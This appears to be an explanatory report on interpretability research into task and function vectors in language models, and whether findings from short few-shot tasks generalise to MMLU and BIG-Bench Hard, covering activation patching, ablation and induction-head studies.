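# Do task representations found on short tasks generalise to MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard?

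## What is a task representation, and how is one found?

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The trained model can also do tasks it wasn't specifically trained for if the prompt contains a few worked examples. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a capable model continues with "Lima", although nothing in the prompt names the task. Researchers use the term in-context learning for doing a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A prompt is few-shot if it contains several worked examples and zero-shot if it contains none.

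"Peru →" is a zero-shot prompt, meaning it contains no examples, and a model could reasonably continue it with a language, a currency or a neighbouring country. Examples that pair countries with their capitals must change something inside the model that leads it to name the capital instead. A task representation is internal activity that makes the model perform a given task (here, naming the capital), as distinct from activity that holds the answer (here, Lima). *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) report isolating such activity as a single vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. When the researchers inserted the vector into the model's internal activity as it processed a prompt without examples, the model did the task.

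Nearly all of their tasks were short, with a brief input, one fixed mapping from input to output, and an answer of one word or label. People also use language models for much more demanding tasks. Two standard benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, are good tests of whether the findings carry over. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks on which earlier models scored below the average human rater.

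### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are mostly transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each token position in the prompt and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds its result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. The same description appears in a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). For one position it looks like this:

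$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in that layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Both 2023 studies used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. It has 28 layers with 16 heads each, and its vectors are 4,096 numbers long.

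Because every component only adds to the stream, a researcher can remove or replace one component's contribution without directly changing the others. The experiments measure how this change affects later layers.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions, mixes information from their residual streams according to those weights, and adds the result to the current position. The model's prediction comes from the residual stream at the last position after the final layer. In the country–capital prompt, the last position is the final arrow. Any information from France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo that contributes to the answer "Lima" therefore has to reach that arrow through attention heads, so both groups looked at the last position.

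Induction heads were already well known. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by two behaviours on a repeated random sequence of tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and raises that token's score as the next output (copying). If "Peru → Lima" had already appeared in the prompt, an induction head could supply the answer. In the example above, Peru is new, so literal copying would give only Paris or Tokyo. Olsson and colleagues proposed that the same heads also match by similarity, and that these heads account for most in-context learning. They rated their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, and as correlational in large models.

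They also used "in-context learning" in a broader sense than this report does. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which includes everything the model gains from a longer context. The studies of task representations are about the narrower, few-shot kind.

### Overwriting and ablation

To show that some internal activity causes a behaviour, researchers intervene on it. The main method is overwriting activations, which most papers call activation patching. Researchers run the model on a source prompt and save a chosen internal vector. Then they run the model on a different prompt, replace the corresponding vector with the saved one, and observe how the output changes.

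Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying activity from a prompt where the behaviour works into one where it fails tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the reverse direction tests whether the activity being replaced was necessary. Ablation also tests necessity. It removes a component's contribution from a working prompt, either by setting it to zero or, more usually, by replacing it with its average over a dataset, and the researcher measures how much performance drops.

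A patching result also can't isolate the task if the two prompts differ in other ways. If the source is the full country–capital prompt and the destination is "Peru →", only the source shows the task, but it is also the only one that shows an answer format and what kind of word usually follows an arrow. A successful patch may have carried any of these. Much of the design of the two 2023 studies is meant to separate them.

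### The task vector

Hendel and colleagues started from a hypothesis about how few-shot prompting works. Write $S$ for the examples and $x$ for the query. The model might first compress the examples into a vector $\theta(S)$ that does not depend on the query, and then apply that vector to the query without going back to the examples:

$$T(S, x) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

An ordinary run of the model doesn't isolate either step. The final arrow can attend to "Peru", so its residual stream may already contain information about Lima. The later layers can also attend directly to the examples, so they can work without a summary.

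Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to keep information about the test query out of the saved state. They ran the model on a prompt such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya →", where Kenya is the dummy, and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer $L$. This saved state is the task vector. They then ran the model on "Peru →" alone, so that the later layers had no examples to use, and replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector at layer $L$. The remaining layers ran as usual. If the output is "Lima", the answer cannot have come from the vector alone, because Peru was not in the prompt that produced it. The layers after $L$ had to combine the vector with information from the position of "Peru".

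The layer $L$ is a free choice. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a separate development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate depth in all the models, even though they had quite different numbers of layers. Hendel and colleagues took this depth as the point where the model has finished working out the rule and begins to apply it.

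They tested 18 tasks in four groups: operations on letters and lists, word translation, grammatical changes such as singular to plural, and factual knowledge such as a country's capital or a person's native language. Every answer was a single token. The seven models were three sizes of LLaMA (7, 13 and 30 billion parameters), three of Pythia (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion) and GPT-J. With the task vector, the models kept roughly 80 to 90% of their few-shot accuracy on average, while zero-shot prompts without it reached only 10 to 20%. Four of the models scored as follows on the country–capital task. Recovery is the share of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy that the vector closes.

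| Model | Zero-shot | With task vector | Few-shot | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 90% |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 104% |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 97% |

The average includes some poor results, even on tasks this simple. GPT-J converted capital letters to lower case perfectly with examples but scored only 0.46 with the vector. Pythia 2.8B scored 0.76 on English-to-Spanish translation with examples and 0.26 with the vector. On other tasks, the vector could improve results very little. For example, LLaMA 30B picked the first letter of a list 96% of the time without any examples.

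Hendel and colleagues then tested whether the vector depends on the particular examples. They made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying the examples and the dummy query each time, and found that vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. They also gave the model examples of one task, such as turning present tense into past, and overwrote the last position with the vector for a conflicting task, such as turning present tense into the "-ing" form. The model performed the vector's task 95% of the time for this pair, and 77% and 78% of the time for two other pairs, even though the original examples were still in the prompt and the later layers could attend to them.

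The procedure also works on newer models. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, repeated it on three sizes of Gemma 3 and again found the best layers in the middle. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples worked better. The exceptions were two counting tasks, which ask how many colours or how many fruits appear in a list of three words. On these, the vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy even with 32 examples in the source prompt, although the models improved a lot when given more examples. It is still unclear why a vector works for capitals but not for counting to three. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that the vector acts like one example blended from all those in the prompt, which would limit what it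 can express.

### The function vector

A task vector is the whole state of one position at one layer, so it contains the output of every component up to that point. Todd and colleagues wanted to know which components matter. They had begun with something close to a task vector, the average last-position state over many antonym prompts. When they added it at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model produced the right antonym for 24.3% of unseen words with no examples. Their next step was to search for the attention heads behind the effect. For the country–capital task the search goes like this:

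1. Collect ten-shot prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first, and average each head's output at the last position over 100 of them. This gives one average vector per head, $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$, for the task $t$.
2. Spoil some other prompts by shuffling the answers: "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Peru →". The countries, the capitals and the layout are all still there, but the pairs no longer follow a rule.
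3. Run the model on a spoiled prompt and overwrite the output of a single head with its average from step 1.
4. Record how much the probability of the right answer's first token rises, and repeat for every head in the model.

The rise in step 4 is the head's causal indirect effect. With $\tilde p$ for the spoiled prompt and $y$ for the first token of the right answer,

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = P\left(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\right) - P\left(y \mid \tilde p\right)$$

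Shuffled prompts are a good design choice because they still show the format and the kind of word expected. Supplying those therefore adds little to a head's score, which mostly reflects how much the head supplies the missing rule.

Todd and colleagues averaged the effect over 25 spoiled prompts per task and over all the tasks that a model could do (18 of them for GPT-J), then ranked the heads. The individual effects are small. The best head in GPT-J raised the probability of the right token by about five percentage points, and the best in Llama 2 70B by less than four. They kept the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, because for most tasks further heads brought little improvement, and 100 heads in Llama 2 70B. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

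$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set of heads $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The country–capital and antonym vectors, for example, come from the same ten heads in GPT-J. Todd and colleagues add the vector to the residual stream at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). This preserves the existing contents of the residual stream, which the task vector overwrites.

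In a few-shot prompt, these function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, here Paris and Tokyo, as induction heads would. The two groups overlap only partly. Three of GPT-J's top ten function-vector heads also had high prefix-matching scores on random repeated tokens, and the other seven did not.

Todd and colleagues built more than 40 tasks, most of which involve mapping one word to another or picking an item from a short list. They also included a few standard datasets, covering film-review sentiment, news topics and CommonsenseQA, whose five-option questions are the closest in the study to MMLU. They did not evaluate vectors on tasks where a model's few-shot accuracy was poor compared with always giving the most common answer. Their main results average over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country–capital, English–French, present–past and singular–plural.

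| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These accuracies count only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten good examples. So the 57.5% for GPT-J means the vector reproduces a little over half of the model's few-shot successes. When Todd and colleagues counted all queries, accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and otherwise stayed about the same. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. The vector does much better when the prompt contains shuffled examples than on a bare query, probably because the shuffled examples still supply the format and the type of answer. Among the six tasks, zero-shot accuracy was highest on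 country–capital, at 83.2%, and lowest on present–past, at 19.7%.

The vectors also work in prompts very different from the ones they came from. GPT-J continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the country–capital vector it continues with Amsterdam. Over many countries, the vector raised the share of continuations that named the right capital within ten tokens from 7.4% to 72.4% for this template, and from 3.9% to 56.7% for one that begins with a visit to the country a couple of years ago. Some combinations of vector and template worked less well. For example, the present–past vector reached only 16.1% on one template. Newer models give similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a country–capital accuracy of 0.665 with a vector from the same prompt template and 0.632 with one from a different template.

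A good part of the country–capital vector's effect may come from pushing the model towards capital cities in general. When Todd and colleagues translated the vector into the words it promotes, they got Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built an artificial vector that promotes the same top 100 words, and it reached 58.1% accuracy, against 83.2% for the real one. Other observations suggest that the real vector does more than this. With "South Africa" as the query, it gives its largest boost to the beginnings of Pretoria, Johannesburg and Durban, and a much smaller one to London or Moscow. For antonyms, the artificial vector reached only 4.8%, against 48.2% for the real one.

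Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in the layers after it, which find the answer. Antonyms are evidence that the vector is not a fixed step from one word to another. If adding $v$ to "big" gave "small" and adding $v$ to "small" gave "big", $2v$ would have to be zero. The vector also has almost no effect in the late layers, where a direct push towards certain words should still work.

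### What the experiments support

People cite these findings to support three claims of very different strength: that the vector is sufficient to trigger a task, that the heads are necessary for it, and that language models generally represent tasks this way.

Both groups tested whether the vector is sufficient to make the model do a task. They inserted it into prompts that didn't indicate the task, and the model did the task, often in contexts quite unlike the one the vector came from. The evidence is good for the tasks where this worked best, but the result holds far better for capitals than for past tenses. The vector is also sufficient only together with all the layers that come after it.

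Neither study tested whether the heads are necessary, which would have meant removing the top-scoring heads and checking whether the model could still answer an intact few-shot prompt. The causal indirect effect measures only what a head can restore in a spoiled prompt, and a head that restores a lot may still be unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the case of two components, either of which can do the job alone. Restoring either one restores the behaviour, but removing either one changes nothing because the other still does the job. Something similar happens in real models, where "backup" heads become active when the usual ones fail. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. If both components are required, removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one has no effect.

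*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states formally that the effect of patching a component depends on how much its activity differs between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activity in the receiving prompt alone. Neither quantity bounds the other. The conflicting-task experiment of Hendel and colleagues comes closer to testing necessity, because the vector displaced a task that the model was otherwise performing. But the experiment replaced the entire state at the last position, so it cannot isolate the effect of particular heads.

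The general claim has the least evidence of the three. Todd and colleagues state it without qualification on their poster ("LLMs represent ICL functions as vectors"), but in their paper they call their tasks relatively simple and function vectors an incomplete account of in-context learning. Patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt the researcher used. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a strong case needs patching to restore the behaviour, ablation to abolish it, a simpler replacement circuit to preserve it, and the effect to hold on examples not used in the search. The 2023 studies show that patching restores the behaviour and that, within short tasks, the effect transfers.

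Later work has complicated the general claim even for simple tasks. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors in Llama 3.1 70B grouped by question format rather than by concept. Vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. This is compatible with the good transfer between templates in Llama-3.1-8B, since vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect on the output. But it makes it harder to call any one vector the model's representation of the task.

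Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the model's task from the residual stream at almost any point in the prompt. But only vectors taken from certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before the answer, could make the model perform that task on another prompt. The residual stream may therefore contain information about the task at tokens where the extraction procedures would find no vector that transfers it.

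Hendel and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether their mechanism extends to problems such as arithmetic reasoning, or to answers longer than one token. They added that such cases may need something more elaborate than a single vector.

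## How do the short tasks differ from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard?

MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) are harder than naming a capital, but for different reasons, and neither is open-ended. A vector that works for capitals might fail on them because the input is longer, the question needs more knowledge or more steps, or the answer is a letter. A benchmark score alone doesn't show which of these caused the failure.

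### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, set out to measure how much knowledge a model picks up in training. Students collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many came from practice material for exams such as the US medical licensing examination. About 14,000 of the questions are for testing, at least 100 per subject, and five more per subject serve as worked examples.

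Each MMLU question has four options, one of them correct, so random guessing scores 25%. The usual prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved questions and then the new one, and ends with "Answer:". The researcher compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred multiple choice because free text is hard to score and has no standard metric.

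Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using real exam results where they had them and educated guesses elsewhere. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% with five examples and 37.7% with none. The smaller versions scored close to chance.

### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench is a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) describes how Suzgun and colleagues selected the hardest of them in 2022. They removed tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human score for comparison, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. Then they removed every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater, which left the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

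BBH has 6,511 questions, with up to 250 per task (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Some researchers count 27 tasks (e.g. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, 2026), because logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects each come in three levels of complexity.

The BIG-Bench Hard tasks have little in common. They include evaluating a logical expression, working out a date, putting adjectives in the right order, spotting the sarcastic sentence and recommending a film. Most have a fixed set of possible answers, often just two. A few, such as sorting a list of words, need a short written answer.

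Researchers usually prompt a model on BBH either to answer directly (answer-only) or to reason first (chain-of-thought). A chain-of-thought prompt shows the model three solved examples with handwritten reasoning, and the model then writes out its own reasoning before it answers. For the expression "not ( ( not not True ) )", the worked answer in Schaeffer and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt takes roughly a hundred words to reach "False". The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, took the most probable option letter as the answer, as on MMLU, instead of having the model write one. Two BBH scores may therefore measure different things.

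### One item of each kind

The MMLU question below comes from high school mathematics. The BBH item is a condensed version of one on shuffled objects.

| | Short task | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Peru → | How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? | Alice has a yellow ball, Bob a blue one, Claire a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob. Which ball does Bob have? |
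| Options | none | (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22, (D) 23 | (A) yellow, (B) blue, (C) pink |
| Answer | Lima | B | A |
| Work needed | recall one fact | count a range, including both ends | follow three swaps |
| Score from guessing | near 0% | 25% | 33% |

People often describe benchmarks like these as "longer and open-ended". That phrase runs together at least five differences.

One difference is input length, though it is smaller than BBH's reputation suggests. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) puts the average BBH input at about 700 characters across tasks, which is a short paragraph. Some inputs are much shorter, such as the logical expression above. MMLU questions range from a single line to a legal scenario of several sentences.

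The benchmarks also differ in the knowledge they need. The country–capital task requires knowledge too, but always of the same kind of fact. One MMLU medical question describes a patient with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the model has to work out which blood vessel the surgeon damaged. BBH items such as the ball puzzle contain all the necessary information, though a few BBH tasks require knowledge of sport or films.

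BBH probably differs from the short tasks most in the number of reasoning steps, although Kazemi and colleagues point out that most of its problems need only a few. Todd and colleagues included some two-step tasks. In one, the model is given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and has to name the capital of the last country. GPT-J answered correctly 32% of the time with ten examples and 15% with the function vector alone, so the vector kept a little under half of the few-shot accuracy. On the plain country–capital task, it reproduced 83% of the few-shot successes. Across six such pairs of one-step and two-step tasks, the vector kept clearly less on the two-step version in four and about the same in two. The comparison is rough, because the list also makes the input longer and the two measures treat the model's few-shot errors differently. But it suggests that a second step can weaken a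 vector even when the answer is still one word.

Answers in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) are about as long as those in the short tasks. An MMLU answer is one letter, which is shorter than a short-task answer such as "Lima". Most BBH answers are a letter, a number or a word. A chain-of-thought prompt makes the output longer by adding reasoning before the answer.

Finally, each question in both benchmarks has one correct answer, whereas some short tasks include inputs with more than one acceptable answer. The antonym data that Todd and colleagues started from listed both "difficult" and "complex" as opposites of "simple", and they had to choose one. A few BBH tasks rest on human judgement, such as whether a typical person would say that someone caused an injury intentionally, but the key still has a single answer. Tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a summary or an essay, need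 other datasets, because a good result on MMLU or BBH wouldn't show that a vector can represent them.

### What the short tasks leave out

The design of the short tasks hides other difficulties. With a query like "Peru →", only the examples specify the task, so a vector representing the task can replace them. An MMLU question states the task itself, so examples may help with the format or style of question but aren't needed to understand it.

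A short task applies the same mapping to every input. In a country-to-capital task, for example, the vector can represent "give the capital" because the model should always do that. The questions in an MMLU subject don't share one mapping. In Hendrycks and colleagues' sample prompt for high school mathematics, the questions involve counting a range of integers, adding powers of the imaginary unit *i*, and converting between made-up units. Apart from the subject, all three share only the requirement to pick a letter, so a vector averaged over such prompts might contain little else. BBH is closer to the short tasks because every ball-swapping puzzle has the same form, although the sequence of swaps changes.

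Scoring on the short tasks is also lenient. Todd and colleagues check only the first token of the answer in their main tests. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) still uses 12 small tasks. On country–capital, for example, the model may write up to five tokens and is marked correct if the expected word appears among them. That is reasonable for capitals, but on BBH's word-sorting task, checking the first token would test little more than whether the model found the first word.

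Perhaps the most important difference is that the researchers selected tasks by opposite criteria. Todd and colleagues left out some tasks because models did them poorly, including choosing the alphabetically first word in a list. Suzgun and colleagues kept only tasks on which models did worse than people, including sorting words. Some BBH tasks are thus similar to, but harder than, tasks that the function-vector study left out. Another BBH task, counting the fruits in a list of fruits and musical instruments, is a longer version of the three-word counting task on which task vectors did poorly.

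It makes sense to leave out tasks the model fails when studying how it succeeds. But the average results for short tasks then cover only tasks the model could already do well from examples, and there is no reason to expect the same average on a benchmark built from tasks that models failed.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

BBH no longer challenges the strongest models. Kazemi and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the best models scored above 90% and developers had stopped reporting scores on it. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which used BBH and a harder version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro, stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Its creators said its benchmarks had fallen behind models' improvements in reasoning and acting as agents. Newer tests have the same problem. *HyperLogic* (2026) compares seven existing reasoning benchmarks, and three frontier models scored within three points of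 each other on five of them.

Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) by replacing each of the 23 BBH tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. Each task has 200 questions, except one that has 120. The inputs are about six times as long on average, and one model's responses were about seven times as long. The researchers also removed shortcuts, such as one in BBH's geometric shapes task, where a drawing with exactly three line commands was always a triangle. Their main score is a harmonic mean over tasks, so a very low score on any one task sharply lowers the overall score. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. More recently, *Pinocchio* (2026) reported that strong models reach about 50% accuracy.

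Interpretability researchers still use the older benchmarks because they mostly study smaller models. They need open weights to read and change a model's internal activity, and searching for important heads takes a very large number of runs. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) tested many small open models with identical prompts and scoring. The table shows its results for four base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. Scores in the "answer text" column are based on the probability of each option's wording instead of its letter.

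| Model | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples | MMLU, answer text | BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.9% | 56.6% | 42.5% | 47.3% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.9% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 51.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.6% | 76.7% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 77.4% | 71.9% | 49.2% | 81.0% | 3.3% |

These models solve enough MMLU and BBH problems for a researcher to study how they do it, while still leaving room for improvement. They solve almost no BBEH problems. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports that 42.9% of Llama-3.1 8B's responses on BBEH contained no answer that the scoring program could extract. That model has so few correct answers to lose that an unchanged score after removing some heads would mean very little.

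### Measuring recovery

A fair comparison between short tasks and benchmarks has to allow for how well the model does without any help. Recovery does this. If $A_0$ is the zero-shot accuracy, $A_k$ the accuracy with $k$ examples, and $A_v$ the zero-shot accuracy with the vector, then

$$R = \frac{A_v - A_0}{A_k - A_0}$$

A vector that adds nothing to zero-shot accuracy has a recovery of 0%, and one that matches few-shot accuracy has a recovery of 100%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the same two reference points, counting a task vector as formed if its accuracy is above zero-shot and close to few-shot. Recovery can exceed 100%. For example, Todd and colleagues added and subtracted three function vectors to make one for "capital of the last country", which scored 60%, against 32% with ten examples.

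The numbers in this table are invented:

| Case | Zero-shot | With vector | Few-shot | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 10% | 66% | 80% | 80% |
| Benchmark, clear question | 70% | 71% | 75% | 20% |
| Benchmark, model unsure of the format | 40% | 68% | 75% | 80% |

On the benchmark with clear questions, the vector raises accuracy by only one point, from 70% to 71%. On the short task, it produces most of the gain that the few-shot examples produce, even though the score with the vector is lower (66%). A paper could truthfully report that the vector keeps 95% of few-shot accuracy on the benchmark, but the model gets nearly all of that accuracy without the vector.

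Recovery is a noisy measure when the gap is small. With 1,000 questions, a score of 71% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. That is 2% of the short task's 70-point gap but 29% of the benchmark's five-point gap, so the 20% in the table could easily be due to chance.

In Vollmer's results on MMLU, five examples raise the scores of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B by only about two points, and they lower that of Qwen3.5 9B by more than five. In the study by Hendel and colleagues, examples raised GPT-J's accuracy on country–capital by 61 points. When the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores is only two points, recovery is mostly noise, and when the gap is negative, recovery has no useful meaning. On BBH, the researcher also has to choose which few-shot score to use. A chain-of-thought prompt both shows the task and lets the model reason before it answers, so a vector that scores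 lower may still have conveyed the task.

### What would count as generalising

The findings from short tasks would generalise to a benchmark if an extracted vector gave high recovery, its effect went beyond the answer format, and the model depended on the same attention heads as on the short tasks.

There is no agreed threshold for high recovery. The fairest standard is what the same method achieves on short tasks in the same model, since even there a function vector often works much less well than the examples. The vector should also be extracted from the model's own activity. Training a vector to raise the score may add something the model doesn't normally use, so its success is weaker evidence about how the model represents the task.

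The invented case with the uncertain format shows why controls matter. The model might know many of the answers but begin with a sentence when the scorer expects a letter. If a vector from an unrelated multiple-choice task raises the score from 40% to 66%, its recovery is 74%, against 80% for the vector from the right task, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the format. Answer format can also make a large difference in practice, as with Qwen3 8B, which scores almost 27 points lower on MMLU when the scoring uses the text of the options.

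Examples can also help for reasons that have little to do with the method they demonstrate. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the model Codex chain-of-thought examples for BBH with deliberately invalid logic but correct final answers. Codex did almost as well as it did with valid examples, and better than with answer-only prompts. A vector taken from such prompts could reproduce much of the improvement without representing a correct way to solve the problem. Useful controls include vectors from other tasks with the same format and vectors from examples with shuffled answers.

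The remaining condition is that the heads found on short tasks are necessary on the benchmark. Ablating them should reduce accuracy clearly more than ablating the same number of other heads, and the drop should not come only from the model losing the ability to produce a letter. This test doesn't depend on the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy. A model that scores 75% on MMLU can fall 50 points before it reaches chance, even if examples never improved its score.

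## Do the attention heads found on short tasks matter on harder benchmarks?

On short tasks, ablating function-vector heads badly damages few-shot performance. No published study appears to have removed the same heads and then tested the model on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) or GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The nearest evidence comes from small models that can barely do the benchmarks, and from more capable models in which researchers removed other kinds of heads.

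### The case for induction heads

Induction heads were the obvious candidates, because Olsson and colleagues had proposed that they account for most in-context learning. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested this in the open models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every head on prefix matching and ablated the top 1% or 3%, about 10 or 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

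Several of their tasks were artificial. In the repetition task, the model sees four-letter sequences labelled "Foo" if they repeat a pair of letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if they are random, and it has to label a new sequence. In another task, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The labels mean nothing in themselves, so without examples the models score about 50%, which is chance. With ten examples, accuracy was as follows:

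| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repetition, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

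Crosbie and Shutova also used seven standard datasets with two possible labels. One of them, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, so its inputs are much longer than "Peru →". They measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, removing 1% of the induction heads reduced this gain considerably more than removing random heads did, on every dataset where examples helped except one about hate speech. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing induction heads reduced the gain by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Accuracy without examples usually fell less than accuracy with ten, which suggests that the heads matter for using the examples and not just for running the model.

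On the artificial tasks, Crosbie and Shutova also tried leaving the heads in place but stopping them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Doing this to the top 1% of heads hurt performance about as much as removing them. They concluded that induction is a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, but allowed that other mechanisms might contribute.

### Why function-vector heads seem to matter more

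One weakness of this conclusion is that some heads score high both as induction heads and as function-vector heads, so an experiment that removes induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tried to separate the two kinds. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B). In each model they scored every head twice, once for prefix matching and once on the causal test that Todd and colleagues used to build function vectors.

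In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most of the models, function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads rank about as high on function-vector score. So ablating more of the top-ranked induction heads also ablates more function-vector heads.

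Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and function-vector heads separately, each time skipping any head that scored in the top 2% for the other type. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads at a time by replacing each head's output with its average over the task data.

They also used different tasks to select the heads and to test them. They randomly chose 26 of the 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues for computing the function-vector scores and kept the other 11 for testing. They then added eight new test tasks: four variants of existing tasks and four "binding" tasks, in which the model has to keep track of which item in the prompt goes with which. Each of the 19 test tasks had 100 prompts with ten examples each.

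Without exclusion, removing function-vector heads did the most damage, followed by induction heads and then random heads. The first two came closer together as more heads were removed. With exclusion, the gap between them was much clearer. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones, whereas removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The results held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another random head, instead of with averages.

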